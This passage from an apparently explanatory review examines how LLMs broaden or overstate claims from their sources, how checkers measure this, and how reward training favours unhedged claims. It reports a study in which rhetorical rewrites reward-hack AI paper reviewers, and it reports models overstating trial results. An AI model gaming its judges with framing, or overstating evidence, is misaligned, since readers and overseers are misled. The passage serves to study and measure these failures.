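The error types are less certain than the overall verdicts. Two annotators agreed closely with the judge about how much the quotations supported 70 claims, but they didn't check the type of error. Judges also differed on the types. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 40 cases of strength inflation in Claude Opus 5's answers, while two other judges found 22 and 20. Even so, none of the three put scope or strength inflation above 9% for any model.

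### Why the rates are so far apart

SmoothScore flagged 46–60% of Claude Sonnet 5's conclusions, while Zhang and colleagues found scope or strength inflation in 3.5% of its cited claims. Differences between models can't explain this gap, because both figures are for the same model.

Part of the gap arises because the judges receive different evidence. Suppose a guideline states that a drug lowers the risk of stroke, and the next paragraph adds that this holds only for people with diabetes. If a model writes "the drug lowers the risk of stroke" and quotes the first sentence, the clinical judge will rate the claim fully supported because it doesn't receive the second paragraph. SmoothScore's skeptic agent reads the whole document and looks specifically for such limits.

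The clinical task is also easier because the experts who wrote the guidelines had already weighed the studies and worded each recommendation, so the model only had to repeat it. A research agent has to weigh the studies itself, on questions that the researchers chose because they have no settled answer. Zhang and colleagues describe their setup as close to the best case for the models.

The unit of analysis matters as much as either of these. Sonnet 5's reports on the largest question set had a median length of 2,125 words, or about 85 sentences of 25 words. If 3.5% of those sentences overstated their sources, a report of that length would contain about three overstatements. SmoothScore extracted between six and seven conclusions per report and flagged 60% of them, or about four. Rates of 3.5% and 60% could describe almost the same number of faults, because the first is a share of all sentences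 and the second is a share of the main conclusions only.

The rate an audit reports can depend heavily on its definitions. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 168 debate questions to commercial search and research tools. It counted an answer as one-sided unless it included points both for and against, and a one-sided answer as overconfident if its tone was also rated the most confident on a five-point scale. Microsoft's Copilot, in its "Think Deeper" mode, was one-sided on 95% of the questions but overconfident on none. A reader of its answers would still have missed the other side of almost every debate. These results date from August 2025, so they are weak evidence about current products.

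Studies get different results even on the basic question of whether a source supports a sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models search the live web and checked each citation against the linked page. GPT-5.4 passed 48% of the time, compared with 77% in Zhang and colleagues' clinical study. Onweller and colleagues' method counts more failures because it applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, while Zhang and colleagues' method applies it only to the nearest claim. As the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, its pass rate fell from 79% to 17%, although the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

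| Study | What the judge compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Singha Roy and colleagues | Each main conclusion with all the cited documents | 23–93% materially overstated |
| Zhang and colleagues | Each cited claim with its quotations | 1–4% broader, 2–8% stronger |
| Onweller and colleagues | Each cited sentence with the linked page | 23–76% unsupported |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Points for and against in each answer | 55–95% one-sided in research modes |

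A clinician who reads a claim beside its quotation can rely on the low rates of scope and strength inflation, at least for questions a guideline answers directly. Someone who reads only the conclusion of a research report should expect rates closer to the SmoothScore rates. Checking a few citations won't reveal the overstatement if the missing condition is in a document the sentence doesn't cite.

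## How to measure a change of scope automatically

Most automatic checks of a summary test whether the source supports each sentence. They are good at catching wrong names and dates but less good at catching changes of scope, because a sentence can closely resemble its source and still be too broad, and the source can fully support a sentence that is much too weak.

### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Early attempts to check summaries with these classifiers were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) traced the failure to length. The classifiers had learned from single sentences, but researchers were giving them whole documents. In one example, a classifier gave a 0.91 probability that a document entailed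 a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence.

Their method compares every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. For the same example, it produced these probabilities of entailment:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
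| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The method keeps the highest number in each column (0.98, 0.99 and 0.04) and averages them, which gives 0.67. A version trained to combine the numbers reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six sets of human-labelled summaries, about 5 points above earlier methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported texts a checker accepts and the share of unsupported texts it catches, so a checker that accepts everything scores 50%.

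Both steps can hide a change of scope. Suppose a paper's results section says "Most patients improved" and its methods section says "We enrolled only adults over 65 with diabetes". The summary "Most patients improved" matches the first sentence exactly, and the second doesn't affect the score. Averaging then lets accurate background sentences offset a broadened conclusion.

*AlignScore* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used larger pieces of text. The metric splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each summary sentence against its best-matching chunk, and averages the scores, as described in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024). It can take a restriction into account if the restriction is in the same chunk as the finding, but in a long paper it often isn't. With 355 million parameters, the model matched or beat metrics built on ChatGPT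 and GPT-4 at the time.

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained a checker, MiniCheck, on harder cases. They had GPT-4 write documents in which the reader must combine two sentences to find support for part of a claim, then rewrite each document without one of those sentences. This taught MiniCheck to check every part of a claim, which should help it detect changes to populations and dates. It has 770 million parameters and was as accurate as GPT-4 on a new benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, at one four-hundredth of the cost.

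But the checker only labels a claim as supported or unsupported, so it can't measure how much the claim's scope has changed. In the dulaglutide trial, 51% of the treated participants reached the blood-sugar target. That supports both "some reached it" and "most reached it", and rules out both "nearly all" and "all". The checker would give both claims in each pair the same label, even though they differ in scope.

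Entailment models also make mistakes with quantifiers. In 2019, Hitomi Yanaka and colleagues tested them on monotonicity, the property that determines whether a claim stays true when a restriction is dropped. BERT, a leading model at the time, was mostly right about contexts like "some patients" but mostly wrong about contexts like "all patients", where a more general word makes the claim stronger. The entailment models that Li and colleagues tested could treat "some kites" as nearly all kites, so a checker built on one could miss a change from "some" to "nearly all". Both tests used models that are now old.

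Current checkers are better, but they still make many errors. Hobbs and Hinson's *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a product they sell that combines the answers of three commercial models. The product scored 79.5% on LLM-AggreFact, level with the best published system in mid-November 2026. The five best published systems were within about a point of one another. Gaps that small mean little, partly because the labels are imperfect. *FaithLens* (2025) reports that 9.1% of the examples in the original versions of LLM-AggreFact and another benchmark were ambiguous, and 6.6% had the wrong label.

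The two rates behind the average are more informative. GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones, while one of its three models alone accepted 89.1% and caught 66.6%. A rule that compared the figures in a claim with those in its source led to 136 rejections, but human annotators had labelled 107 of those claims as supported. The benchmark reports results by dataset, not by type of error, so these figures don't show how many dropped restrictions a checker would catch.

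### Atomic facts and the missing restriction

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, wanted to give credit for partly correct text. In biographies written by ChatGPT, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each response into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and calculated the share that a trusted source supports:

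f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[a is supported by C]

Here A is the list of atomic facts in response y, and C is the source, such as Wikipedia. The sum runs over every fact a in A, and the bracketed term is 1 if C supports the fact and 0 if not. A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answers. ChatGPT scored 58.3% in 2023 based on human annotators' labels, and an automatic version of the metric came within 2 points of the human scores.

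The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, restates these assumptions. Min and colleagues tested biographies partly because they contain specific claims. Generics violate the first assumption, and medical studies violate the second, because a study's conclusion matters more than its other details.

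Suppose the source says that over 26 weeks, weekly injections of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes. A model summarizes it like this: "Dulaglutide is a weekly injection. A 26-week trial compared it with a placebo. It controls blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes."

| Atomic fact | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Dulaglutide is a weekly injection | Yes |
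| The trial lasted 26 weeks | Yes |
| The trial compared dulaglutide with a placebo | Yes |
| Dulaglutide controls blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes | No, the trial enrolled only youths |

The score is 3/4, or 0.75. A summary that got the conclusion right but wrongly gave the trial's length as 52 weeks would also score 0.75, although it would mislead most readers less. Adding six more correct details to the first summary would raise its score to 9/10 without fixing the conclusion.

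Tang, Laban and Durrett give a real example with the same score. In an interview, one guest accepted that airlines can't control the weather but thought they could control labour problems. According to the summary, experts disagreed with the airlines about both. The interview supported three of the summary's four atomic facts, but not the fourth, which extended the disagreement to the weather.

Splitting a sentence into separate facts can also remove a restriction before the checking starts. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." An earlier system, RefChecker, extracted the fact that France has a population of 64.5 million and put the year and the exclusion into separate facts. Similarly, a faithful sentence about youths and a broadened one about everybody can both produce the fact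 "dulaglutide controls blood sugar". The checker then gives that fact the same verdict for both sentences.

TriQua avoids this by attaching such details to the main fact as qualifiers. It added at least one qualifier to 44% of the facts in a set of biographies and 39% of those in longer answers on varied topics, so bare facts would often leave out details. Its score counts the main fact as one unit and each qualifier as another. If the year in the French example were wrong, the sentence would still score 2/3. On the biographies, these scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with human scores.

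This only partly solves the problem for scope. A conclusion with the right dose, duration and comparison but the wrong population loses one unit out of five. A summary that omits the population loses nothing unless the checker rejects the main fact, because there is no qualifier to mark wrong.

The penalty for a broadened conclusion also depends on how finely a system splits the text. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of facts per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9 across methods. One broadened conclusion would lower the score by about 5 points with the method that produced the fewest facts and about 3 points with the one that produced the most.

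*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives a rule for which context to keep. Missing context matters only if restoring it would change the verdict. In the four-fact example, changing "people" back to "youths" would change the fourth fact's verdict to supported, so the age group matters.

Checking a short claim whole is often better than splitting it into parts. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared methods on claims that came with their evidence. With one model, checking the whole claim scored 86.2 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The splitting method TriQua scored 85.9, and two other splitting methods scored lower. With a second model, checking the whole claim scored 87.6 and TriQua scored 83.5. TriQua was sometimes too strict because it rejected a whole claim if it rejected any part.

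### Testing entailment in both directions

The tools above test whether the source supports the restatement, but not the reverse. Testing both directions separates claims that became stronger from claims that became weaker. It takes three steps:

1. Find the finding that the restatement is about and write it as one sentence, including any restrictions that appear elsewhere in the source. The whole paper won't do, because a one-line summary can never entail a whole paper.
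2. Test whether this sentence entails the restatement.
3. Test whether the restatement entails this sentence.

| Source entails restatement | Restatement entails source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Strength kept |
| Yes | No | Weakened |
| No | Yes | Strengthened |
| No | No | Shifted |

Take the clinic with 100 patients, 20 of whom have diabetes, and the finding "most of the clinic's diabetic patients improved". Here are five restatements:

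| Restatement | Result |
|---|---|
| More than half of the clinic's diabetic patients improved | Kept |
| Some of the clinic's diabetic patients improved | Weakened |
| All of the clinic's diabetic patients improved | Strengthened |
| Most of the clinic's patients improved | Shifted |
| Diabetic patients improve | Depends on the theory of generics |

With "most", neither sentence in the fourth result entails the other, even though most people would say that dropping "diabetic" made the claim broader. A study that counted only strengthened claims would therefore miss many dropped restrictions. To catch them, it should also check whether the group in the restatement contains the group in the original.

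The generic in the last row could get any of the four results:

| Meaning of "diabetic patients improve" | Result |
|---|---|
| More than half of the clinic's diabetic patients improve | Kept |
| Nearly all of them improve | Strengthened |
| More than 20% of them improve | Weakened |
| Diabetic patients everywhere tend to improve | Shifted |

The first two meanings follow theories that require the claim to be true of a majority or nearly all of the category. The third is possible in Tessler and Goodman's account, where the threshold can be low. The last treats the sentence as a claim about diabetic patients in general, which neither follows from the clinic's results nor guarantees them. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the sentence doesn't determine which meaning is right. In practice, evaluators can count generics separately and ask readers what percentage they infer from them,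 as Clelland and Haigh did with headlines.

Past-tense claims can also produce a misleading result. "Over 26 weeks, the drug controlled blood sugar" entails "the drug controlled blood sugar", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the test classifies the restatement as weaker. Many readers will still assume that the effect lasts, which the test misses because it measures only what a sentence commits its writer to.

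Running two tests also makes an error more likely. If a classifier is right 80% of the time in each direction and its mistakes are independent, both answers will be right for only 64% of pairs.

### Scoring certainty, causation and overstatement

Graded measures score how strong a claim is, or how far it goes beyond its evidence. In 2021, Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens published one for the certainty of scientific findings. It covers a sentence's overall certainty and six aspects of it: number, extent, probability, condition, suggestion and framing. For example, "completely" expresses certainty about extent, and "demonstrate" frames a result confidently.

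James and colleagues used these aspects to study which wording accompanies overstatement in machine-learning papers. Claims with higher overstatement scores expressed more certainty about probability, extent and number, but slightly less in their framing. Words such as "show" and "demonstrate" are therefore poor signs of overstatement, at least in this field. Conditions are the aspect closest to scope, but they appeared in fewer than 5% of claims, which was too few to analyse.

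Measuring a claim's certainty doesn't measure its scope, because a claim can be certain but narrow ("some diabetic patients definitely improved") or uncertain but broad ("patients may improve").

In 2021, Dustin Wright and Isabelle Augenstein published a measure of exaggeration in health press releases. It places the main claims of a release and the paper it describes on the same four-step scale: no relationship, correlation, possible causation and direct causation. Changing "is associated with" to "may reduce" moves a claim up one step, and changing it to "reduces" moves it up two. The measure also records when a release is more cautious than the paper. It doesn't record a change of population, so "reduces the risk in women" and "reduces the risk" are on the same step.

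RIGOURATE, the system built by James and colleagues, scores any kind of overstatement from 0 to 1. To test it, they wrote several versions of a claim from a paper about embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text, and kept the evidence the same.

| Wording | Score |
|---|---|
| "We formally prove" that embeddings converge at the origin | 0.85 |
| Embeddings show a "consistent inward movement", which "clarifies" neglected regions | 0.6 |
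| "We find" that embeddings move towards the origin during training | 0.2 |
| "Our observations suggest" that this movement is "one of several dynamics" | 0.1 |

The order is sensible, but the model's scores differ from the reference scores by 0.15 on average, so it can't reliably distinguish 0.1 from 0.2. Its agreement with the reference scores was 0.58, where 1 is perfect, up from 0.32 before training on this task. The best models without this training reached 0.49. Training on text alone gave 0.53, so some of the relevant evidence was in the papers' figures and tables.

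Because the reference scores came from language models, agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Like SmoothScore, the scale cannot show that a claim is too weak.

### Checklists and rules for overclaiming

Another way to measure overstatement is to ask an LLM judge many specific questions. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a model write five groups of six questions for checking a summary. One question is whether the summary drops hedges such as "may" or "suggests". Another is whether it leaves out a condition or exception that changes the meaning. The judge answers each question with a score from 1 to 10 and averages the scores in each group. A small network, trained on English examples labelled by people, then turns the five averages into a verdict.

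In tests on other languages with Qwen3-235B as the judge, the checklist raised average balanced accuracy on summaries to 74.9%, from 70.1% when the judge simply gave a verdict. For answers based on retrieved passages, a different checklist raised the average from 76.7% to 81.6%. In Burmese, however, the simple verdict did better.

The list for summaries covers certainty much more thoroughly than scope. At least nine of its 30 questions are about presenting something uncertain as certain, one is about omitted conditions, and one other mentions scope. Almost all of these questions are about overstatement. The list for retrieved answers is more balanced. One question covers time frame, population and location, and another covers both unwarranted confidence and unwarranted ambiguity.

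The group averages are hard to interpret. In the certainty group, a high answer indicates a problem for four questions and accuracy for the other two. If the judge answers literally, a perfect summary averages (4 × 1 + 2 × 10) / 6 = 4 and the worst possible one averages 7. The network can learn to use that narrow range, but a person who saw "4 out of 10 for certainty" would misread it. The human labels cover only overall faithfulness, so the results don't show that the certainty questions match people's judgments of certainty.

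Rule lists are easier to understand. The detector in *meta-pipe* looks for 12 patterns in draft reviews, including these:

| Pattern | Example it would flag |
|---|---|
| Results vary widely between studies | "Treatment consistently improves" the outcome |
| The studies were too small to find a difference | "No difference in mortality was found" in two trials with 200 patients |
| Nobody tested the comparison | "Superior to standard chemotherapy" |
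| The population is too broad | "All patients with cancer should" have a treatment tested in one type of breast cancer |

A writer can see what to fix from a flag more easily than from a score of 0.6. But applying most of these rules correctly requires facts about the studies as well as the wording. "Consistently improves" is accurate if every trial found an improvement. The sentence about mortality may be literally true, and it misleads only because readers will infer that the treatments are equally safe. None of the 12 patterns covers excessive hedging. The developers also haven't measured how many of the detector's flags are correct or how many overclaims it misses, so it is better used to find sentences to recheck than to compare models.

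### How to report the results

A study of scope distortion should report strengthened and weakened claims separately. If one model strengthens 18 of 100 claims and weakens 2, and another strengthens 10 and weakens 10, both have an error rate of 20%. Subtracting weakened claims from strengthened ones gives the second model a score of zero, as if it had changed nothing. Shifted claims and generics need their own counts, because the two-way test can't assign them a direction.

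The study should also break the results down by quantifier, restriction, tense, certainty, causal wording and advice. Otherwise the total may depend mostly on one category, as Peters and Chin-Yee's did on tense. This breakdown requires a large sample. If 3 of 200 claims have a dropped restriction, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%, which is too wide to rank most models.

The checker's own mistakes can be larger than the effect it is supposed to measure. Suppose 5% of claims are distorted, and a checker has the same rates as GauntletScore on LLM-AggreFact. It will flag

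0.05 × 0.772 + 0.95 × 0.181 ≈ 0.21

or 21% of the claims, and fewer than one in five of those flags will be correct. If the two rates are known, the true share can be estimated:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the estimate is (0.2106 − 0.181) / (0.772 − 0.181), or 5%. Its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the two rates, so researchers should measure them on a sample of the same texts, with people labelling changes of scope instead of general support.

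People are also needed to compare the model's summaries with skilled writers' summaries of the same sources. Without that comparison, readers can't judge whether a 10% rate of strengthened claims is high. The same graders should assess both sets without knowing who wrote each summary. Two graders should independently grade some of the pairs, to show how much of the disagreement with the automatic checker is ordinary disagreement between people.

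Finally, the measure has to account for the length of the summary. Counting distortions per 100 claims avoids penalizing long summaries, but it favours models that make very few claims. Min and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in FActScore, which measures only how much of a response is supported. A later method, SAFE, also compares the number of supported facts with a target. If the target is 20, a response with four facts, all supported, has a precision of 100% but a recall of 20%, for an F1 of 33%. A response with 18 supported facts out of 20 gets 90% on all three. A study of scope could likewise measure recall by listing each source's main findings in advance and counting how many the summary reports at their original strength.

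## Why training favours broad claims and how to penalize them

A developer who can measure changes of scope can also train a model to avoid them. Researchers have suggested three reasons why models broaden claims: the training text is full of generics, developers and users want short answers, and raters mark down answers that contain hedges. The evidence is strongest for the third.

### Generics and hedges in the training text

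DeJesus and colleagues found generics in most of the psychology papers they examined, so a model that imitates such papers will presumably write generics too. This inference is plausible but rests on indirect evidence. A proper test would be to train models on text with different shares of generics and compare their summaries.

The training text is a poorer explanation for missing hedges. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) counted phrases in posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites included in a widely used training dataset. In answers, "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 436 times per million words, about four times as often as "I'm sure" and "It must be", which appeared 104 times. In questions, the expressions of certainty were more common, at 280 times per million words compared with 222. A model that only imitated the people answering would therefore hedge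 fairly often.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The earlier versions hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the later ones did the reverse. These models are now very old, but the comparison suggests that preference training removed hedges the models had already learned to use.

### Pressure to be brief

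In preference training, a language model learns any bias in the reward model. For *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. They padded correct answers from about 170 words to about 480 and checked how often each reward model still preferred them to a wrong answer. The oldest model preferred the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones preferred it less often, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for a preference for long answers.

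A language model trained on such scores could learn to cut words, and qualifications are easy to cut. But the experiment doesn't show that reward models penalize restrictions, because a restriction such as "over 65 with diabetes" changes what a claim means, while padding adds nothing to a maths answer. A preference for brevity also doesn't explain well why a model would drop "some", since that saves only one word.

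Raising a model's length limit doesn't solve the problem by itself. *MaxIM* (2026) considers a summarizer rewarded only for how well its summary helps predict some outcome. If the useful information takes up a small part of the permitted length, the model can fill the rest with fluent, plausible text that isn't based on the source, and its reward won't fall.

### How raters score hedged answers

Human raters seem to prefer plain statements to both hedges and expressions of certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that, in datasets of human preferences, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones, while expressions of certainty appeared in 2.95% of rejected answers and 2.72% of chosen ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspected something slightly different, that raters favour confident answers.

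A reward model trained on such data exaggerated the preference. On average, it scored plain openings such as "The answer is" at 4.03, openings that stressed certainty at 0.82, and hedged ones at −1.86. In an experiment with trivia questions, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that stressed certainty, but relied on hedged answers only about 10% of the time. So a model that learns to write plainly will sound certain even if it never says it is certain.

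Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five reward models scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one, although the hedged one misleads less. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

LLM judges can make this mistake even when they are given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, then added phrases that changed how certain the answer sounded but not whether it was right. The table shows the share of 844 correct GPT-4 answers that each of two judges accepted.

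| Judge | Plain | With added certainty | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |

The larger judge was much less affected, so the bias may be smaller still in current models. Human judges in the same study based their verdicts on correctness and ignored the hedges. This is compatible with the preference data, because people may count a hedge as a flaw when choosing the better of two answers, even if they can ignore it when deciding whether an answer is right.

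Raters also don't always prefer what helps them. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered questions more accurately when the model hedged in the first person, but trusted the model less and were more reluctant to act on its answers. If those people had been rating the model, they might well have scored the hedged answers lower, even though those answers helped them more.

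### Whether AI reviewers reward broader scope

Those studies changed how certain an answer sounded. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested scope more directly. The study used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each rewrite changed one aspect of the presentation while aiming to keep the methods and results the same. For scope, the bolder version framed the work as broadly as the evidence allowed, and the more cautious one tied it to the settings the researchers had tested. Five AI reviewers then rated every version on a scale up to 10. The table shows the average change from the original paper's rating for the three aspects that affected ratings most.

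| Aspect | Bolder version | More cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Scope | +0.14 | −0.29 |

Broader scope raised ratings, but narrower scope lowered them by about twice as much. The broader versions were 9 percentage points more likely than the narrower ones to be rated 6 or higher, meaning at least a weak recommendation to accept. But under the ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 rated Opus 4.8's broader versions slightly below the originals.

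Stricter instructions didn't reduce the gap between ratings for broad and narrow scope. Li and colleagues told the reviewers to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Ratings fell by 1.36 points on average, but the gap was 0.43 points, compared with 0.42 under the ordinary instructions.

The rewriting models were told to stay within the evidence, so the result doesn't show that AI reviewers reward false claims. Some of the narrow versions may also have understated a paper's findings and deserved their lower ratings. But a developer who trained a model on such a reviewer's ratings would be rewarding it for avoiding narrow claims, including accurate ones.

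### Deriving a penalty

A simple calculation shows what a better reward would have to do. It is an illustration, not a method that anyone has tested. Suppose a model can write either "most patients benefit" or the weaker "some patients benefit". It is sure that the evidence supports the weaker claim and thinks there is a probability p that it supports the stronger one. Let a be the cost of overstating and b the cost of understating. The expected costs are

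stronger claim: a × (1 − p)

weaker claim: b × p

The model should write the stronger claim only if its expected cost is lower, which happens when

p > a / (a + b)

If a is 3 and b is 1, the threshold is 0.75. At p = 0.6, the expected penalty is 1.2 for the stronger claim and 0.6 for the weaker one, so the model should write "some". At p = 0.9, the expected penalties are 0.3 and 0.9, so it should write "most".

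| Cost of overstating (a) | Cost of understating (b) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first row roughly represents raters who dislike weak claims and never check strong ones against the source. The model then does best by making the strongest claim available, however unlikely it is to be true. The last row represents a checker that penalizes only overstatement, so the model always weakens its claims or leaves them out.

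Omitting a finding needs its own penalty. With a = 3 and b = 1, whichever of the two claims has the lower expected penalty has one of at most 0.75, reached at p = 0.75. In general, that maximum is ab/(a + b). If the penalty for omission is lower than this, the model will omit the finding in uncertain cases, where a reader most needs to know what the evidence shows. If it is higher, making one of the two claims is always better than omitting the finding.

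The rule also assumes that p is accurate, and no choice of a and b can correct for an error in p. A model that estimates p at 0.8 when it is really 0.6 will write "most" and incur an expected penalty of 1.2 instead of 0.6.

An unequal penalty also rewards models for understating their estimates. Suppose a model has to state what percentage of patients benefit, and each point too high is penalized three times as much as each point too low. The model then minimizes its expected penalty by giving the figure it thinks has a 75% chance of being exceeded. If it considers every figure from 40% to 80% equally likely, that figure is 50%, although its average estimate is 60%. Giving 50% conflicts with the rule in Claude's constitution against conveying less confidence than the model has. A better design would apply unequal penalties only to the choice between unhedged claims, and let the model avoid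 most of the penalty by giving the range or writing "probably most".

### Who should set the costs

*Relying on the Unreliable* recommends different thresholds for different uses, with more tolerance for expressions of certainty in entertainment than in critical work. It also suggests measuring how people in a given setting respond to a model's wording before choosing a threshold. Its own experiment shows why such measurements matter. Participants saw answers from a fictional AI system and decided whether to rely on each one. Some early wrong answers sounded certain in one group, while some early correct answers sounded doubtful in another. After that, the wording was accurate.

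| Early fault | Score in early rounds | Score in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers sounded certain | 76% | 86% |
| Correct answers sounded doubtful | 66% | 98% |

Doubtful wording did more damage at first, but people recovered from it almost completely. People who had seen overconfident answers still did worse in the later rounds. This lasting effect is a reason to make a larger than b where users return often, but the evidence is limited because each group started with only 25 people and the questions were about capital cities.

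The harm from overstating or understating a claim depends on the claim as well as the field. In medicine, overstating a benefit can lead a patient to take a useless drug, but understating a side effect can be just as harmful, so a single high value of a for every medical claim would be a mistake. For "the drug causes liver damage", b might reasonably exceed a. Clinicians and patient groups are better placed than a model's developer to compare these harms, and a hospital could choose the values for its own system within limits set by a regulator.

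For casual use, the developer has to set the default penalties because nobody else is there to do it. Roughly equal penalties are reasonable for a question about a film, but someone chatting about a diet may still act on the answer. Users should be able to ask for more caution or less detail, but they shouldn't be able to change the penalties by accident, for instance by sounding hopeful.

### Training models to match their wording to their confidence

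Several methods train models to express the confidence they have. Most use a measure that Yona and colleagues proposed in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). To estimate a model's confidence in a claim, researchers ask the same question many times and count how often the other answers don't contradict it. An LLM judge then rates how certain the claim sounds. For a response with a set of claims A, the score is

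F = 1 − (1 / |A|) × Σ |D(a) − C(a)|

where D(a) is how certain claim a sounds and C(a) is the model's confidence in it, both from 0 to 1. (Here a stands for a claim, not a cost.) If 6 of 10 answers agree and the model states its answer flatly, the score is 0.6. If it says "likely", which people take to mean about 60%, the score is close to 1. If it says "almost impossible", the score falls again, so the measure penalizes both too little hedging and too much. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 when researchers average the results evenly across levels of confidence.

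An earlier method, from *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band et al., 2024), trained a model to write passages from which people could make well-calibrated forecasts, using substitutes for human forecasters during training. People's forecasts became better calibrated, and accuracy matched or exceeded that of models trained only to be factual. The benefit carried over to scientific questions and biographies, which were not in the training data. This approach comes closest to penalizing a summary for what it leads readers to believe.

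Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used a simpler procedure called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They sampled ten answers to each of several thousand trivia questions, added to each answer a hedge that matched how often the samples agreed, and trained the model on the results. Faithfulness scores rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79 in three small models. Asking the models to hedge, without this training, gave scores of at most 0.59. Accuracy fell by up to 3.6 percentage points in the model they examined most closely.

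The trained model also became too cautious about some answers it was confident in. In 54% of its responses on the trivia test, it gave an answer but called it "impossible" or "almost impossible", for example by saying it was almost impossible that a certain person directed a film. This wording may accurately reflect the model's uncertainty, since it gets only about 22% of these questions right, but "I don't know" would be more useful.

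*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, June 2026) makes this kind of match part of a reinforcement-learning reward. The models attach a confidence score to each sentence and get a higher reward when this score matches how consistent their answers are. They also predict how well their scores will match, and good responses get more weight in training when that prediction is accurate. A second model then turns the confidence scores into hedges. The table gives averages over ten tasks, after training on one set of trivia questions. The matching score is a revised version of the one above.

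| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: match | Correct | Qwen3 8B: match | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Eikema and colleagues' method | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reward without self-prediction | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Full method | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The last two rows are for numerical scores. After the second model turned the numbers into words, the results were 0.82 and 0.83. Both models beat GPT-5, which scored 0.61 with a special prompt, though they have far less knowledge than GPT-5. Because the number is separate from the wording, a developer could also train the confidence scores once, then let a hospital and a film website apply different thresholds to them.

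All these methods match a claim to the model's own confidence, not to a source. They would penalize scope distortion only if C(a) were the probability that the source supports the claim as written.

### Rewarding agreement with evidence

Reinforcement learning often rewards only correct final answers, which can worsen a model's use of evidence. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that such rewards increased unfaithful reasoning in small models even when their answers were right. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) measured the effect in a seven-billion-parameter model that searches and cites medical sources. In the paper's example, a model recommends the right heart drug but reports a 38% reduction in events, when the trial found 14%.

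One remedy is to have a smaller entailment model check each claim against the passages it cites. If any claim scores 0.7 or less, the response gets no credit for a correct answer and loses further points. A response whose three claims score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5 averages 0.8 but still fails because of the third claim, so accurate background can't make up for an inflated conclusion.

| Training | Correct answers | Claims uncited or unsupported by their citations | Overclaiming score (0–5, higher is better) |
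|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 3.10 |
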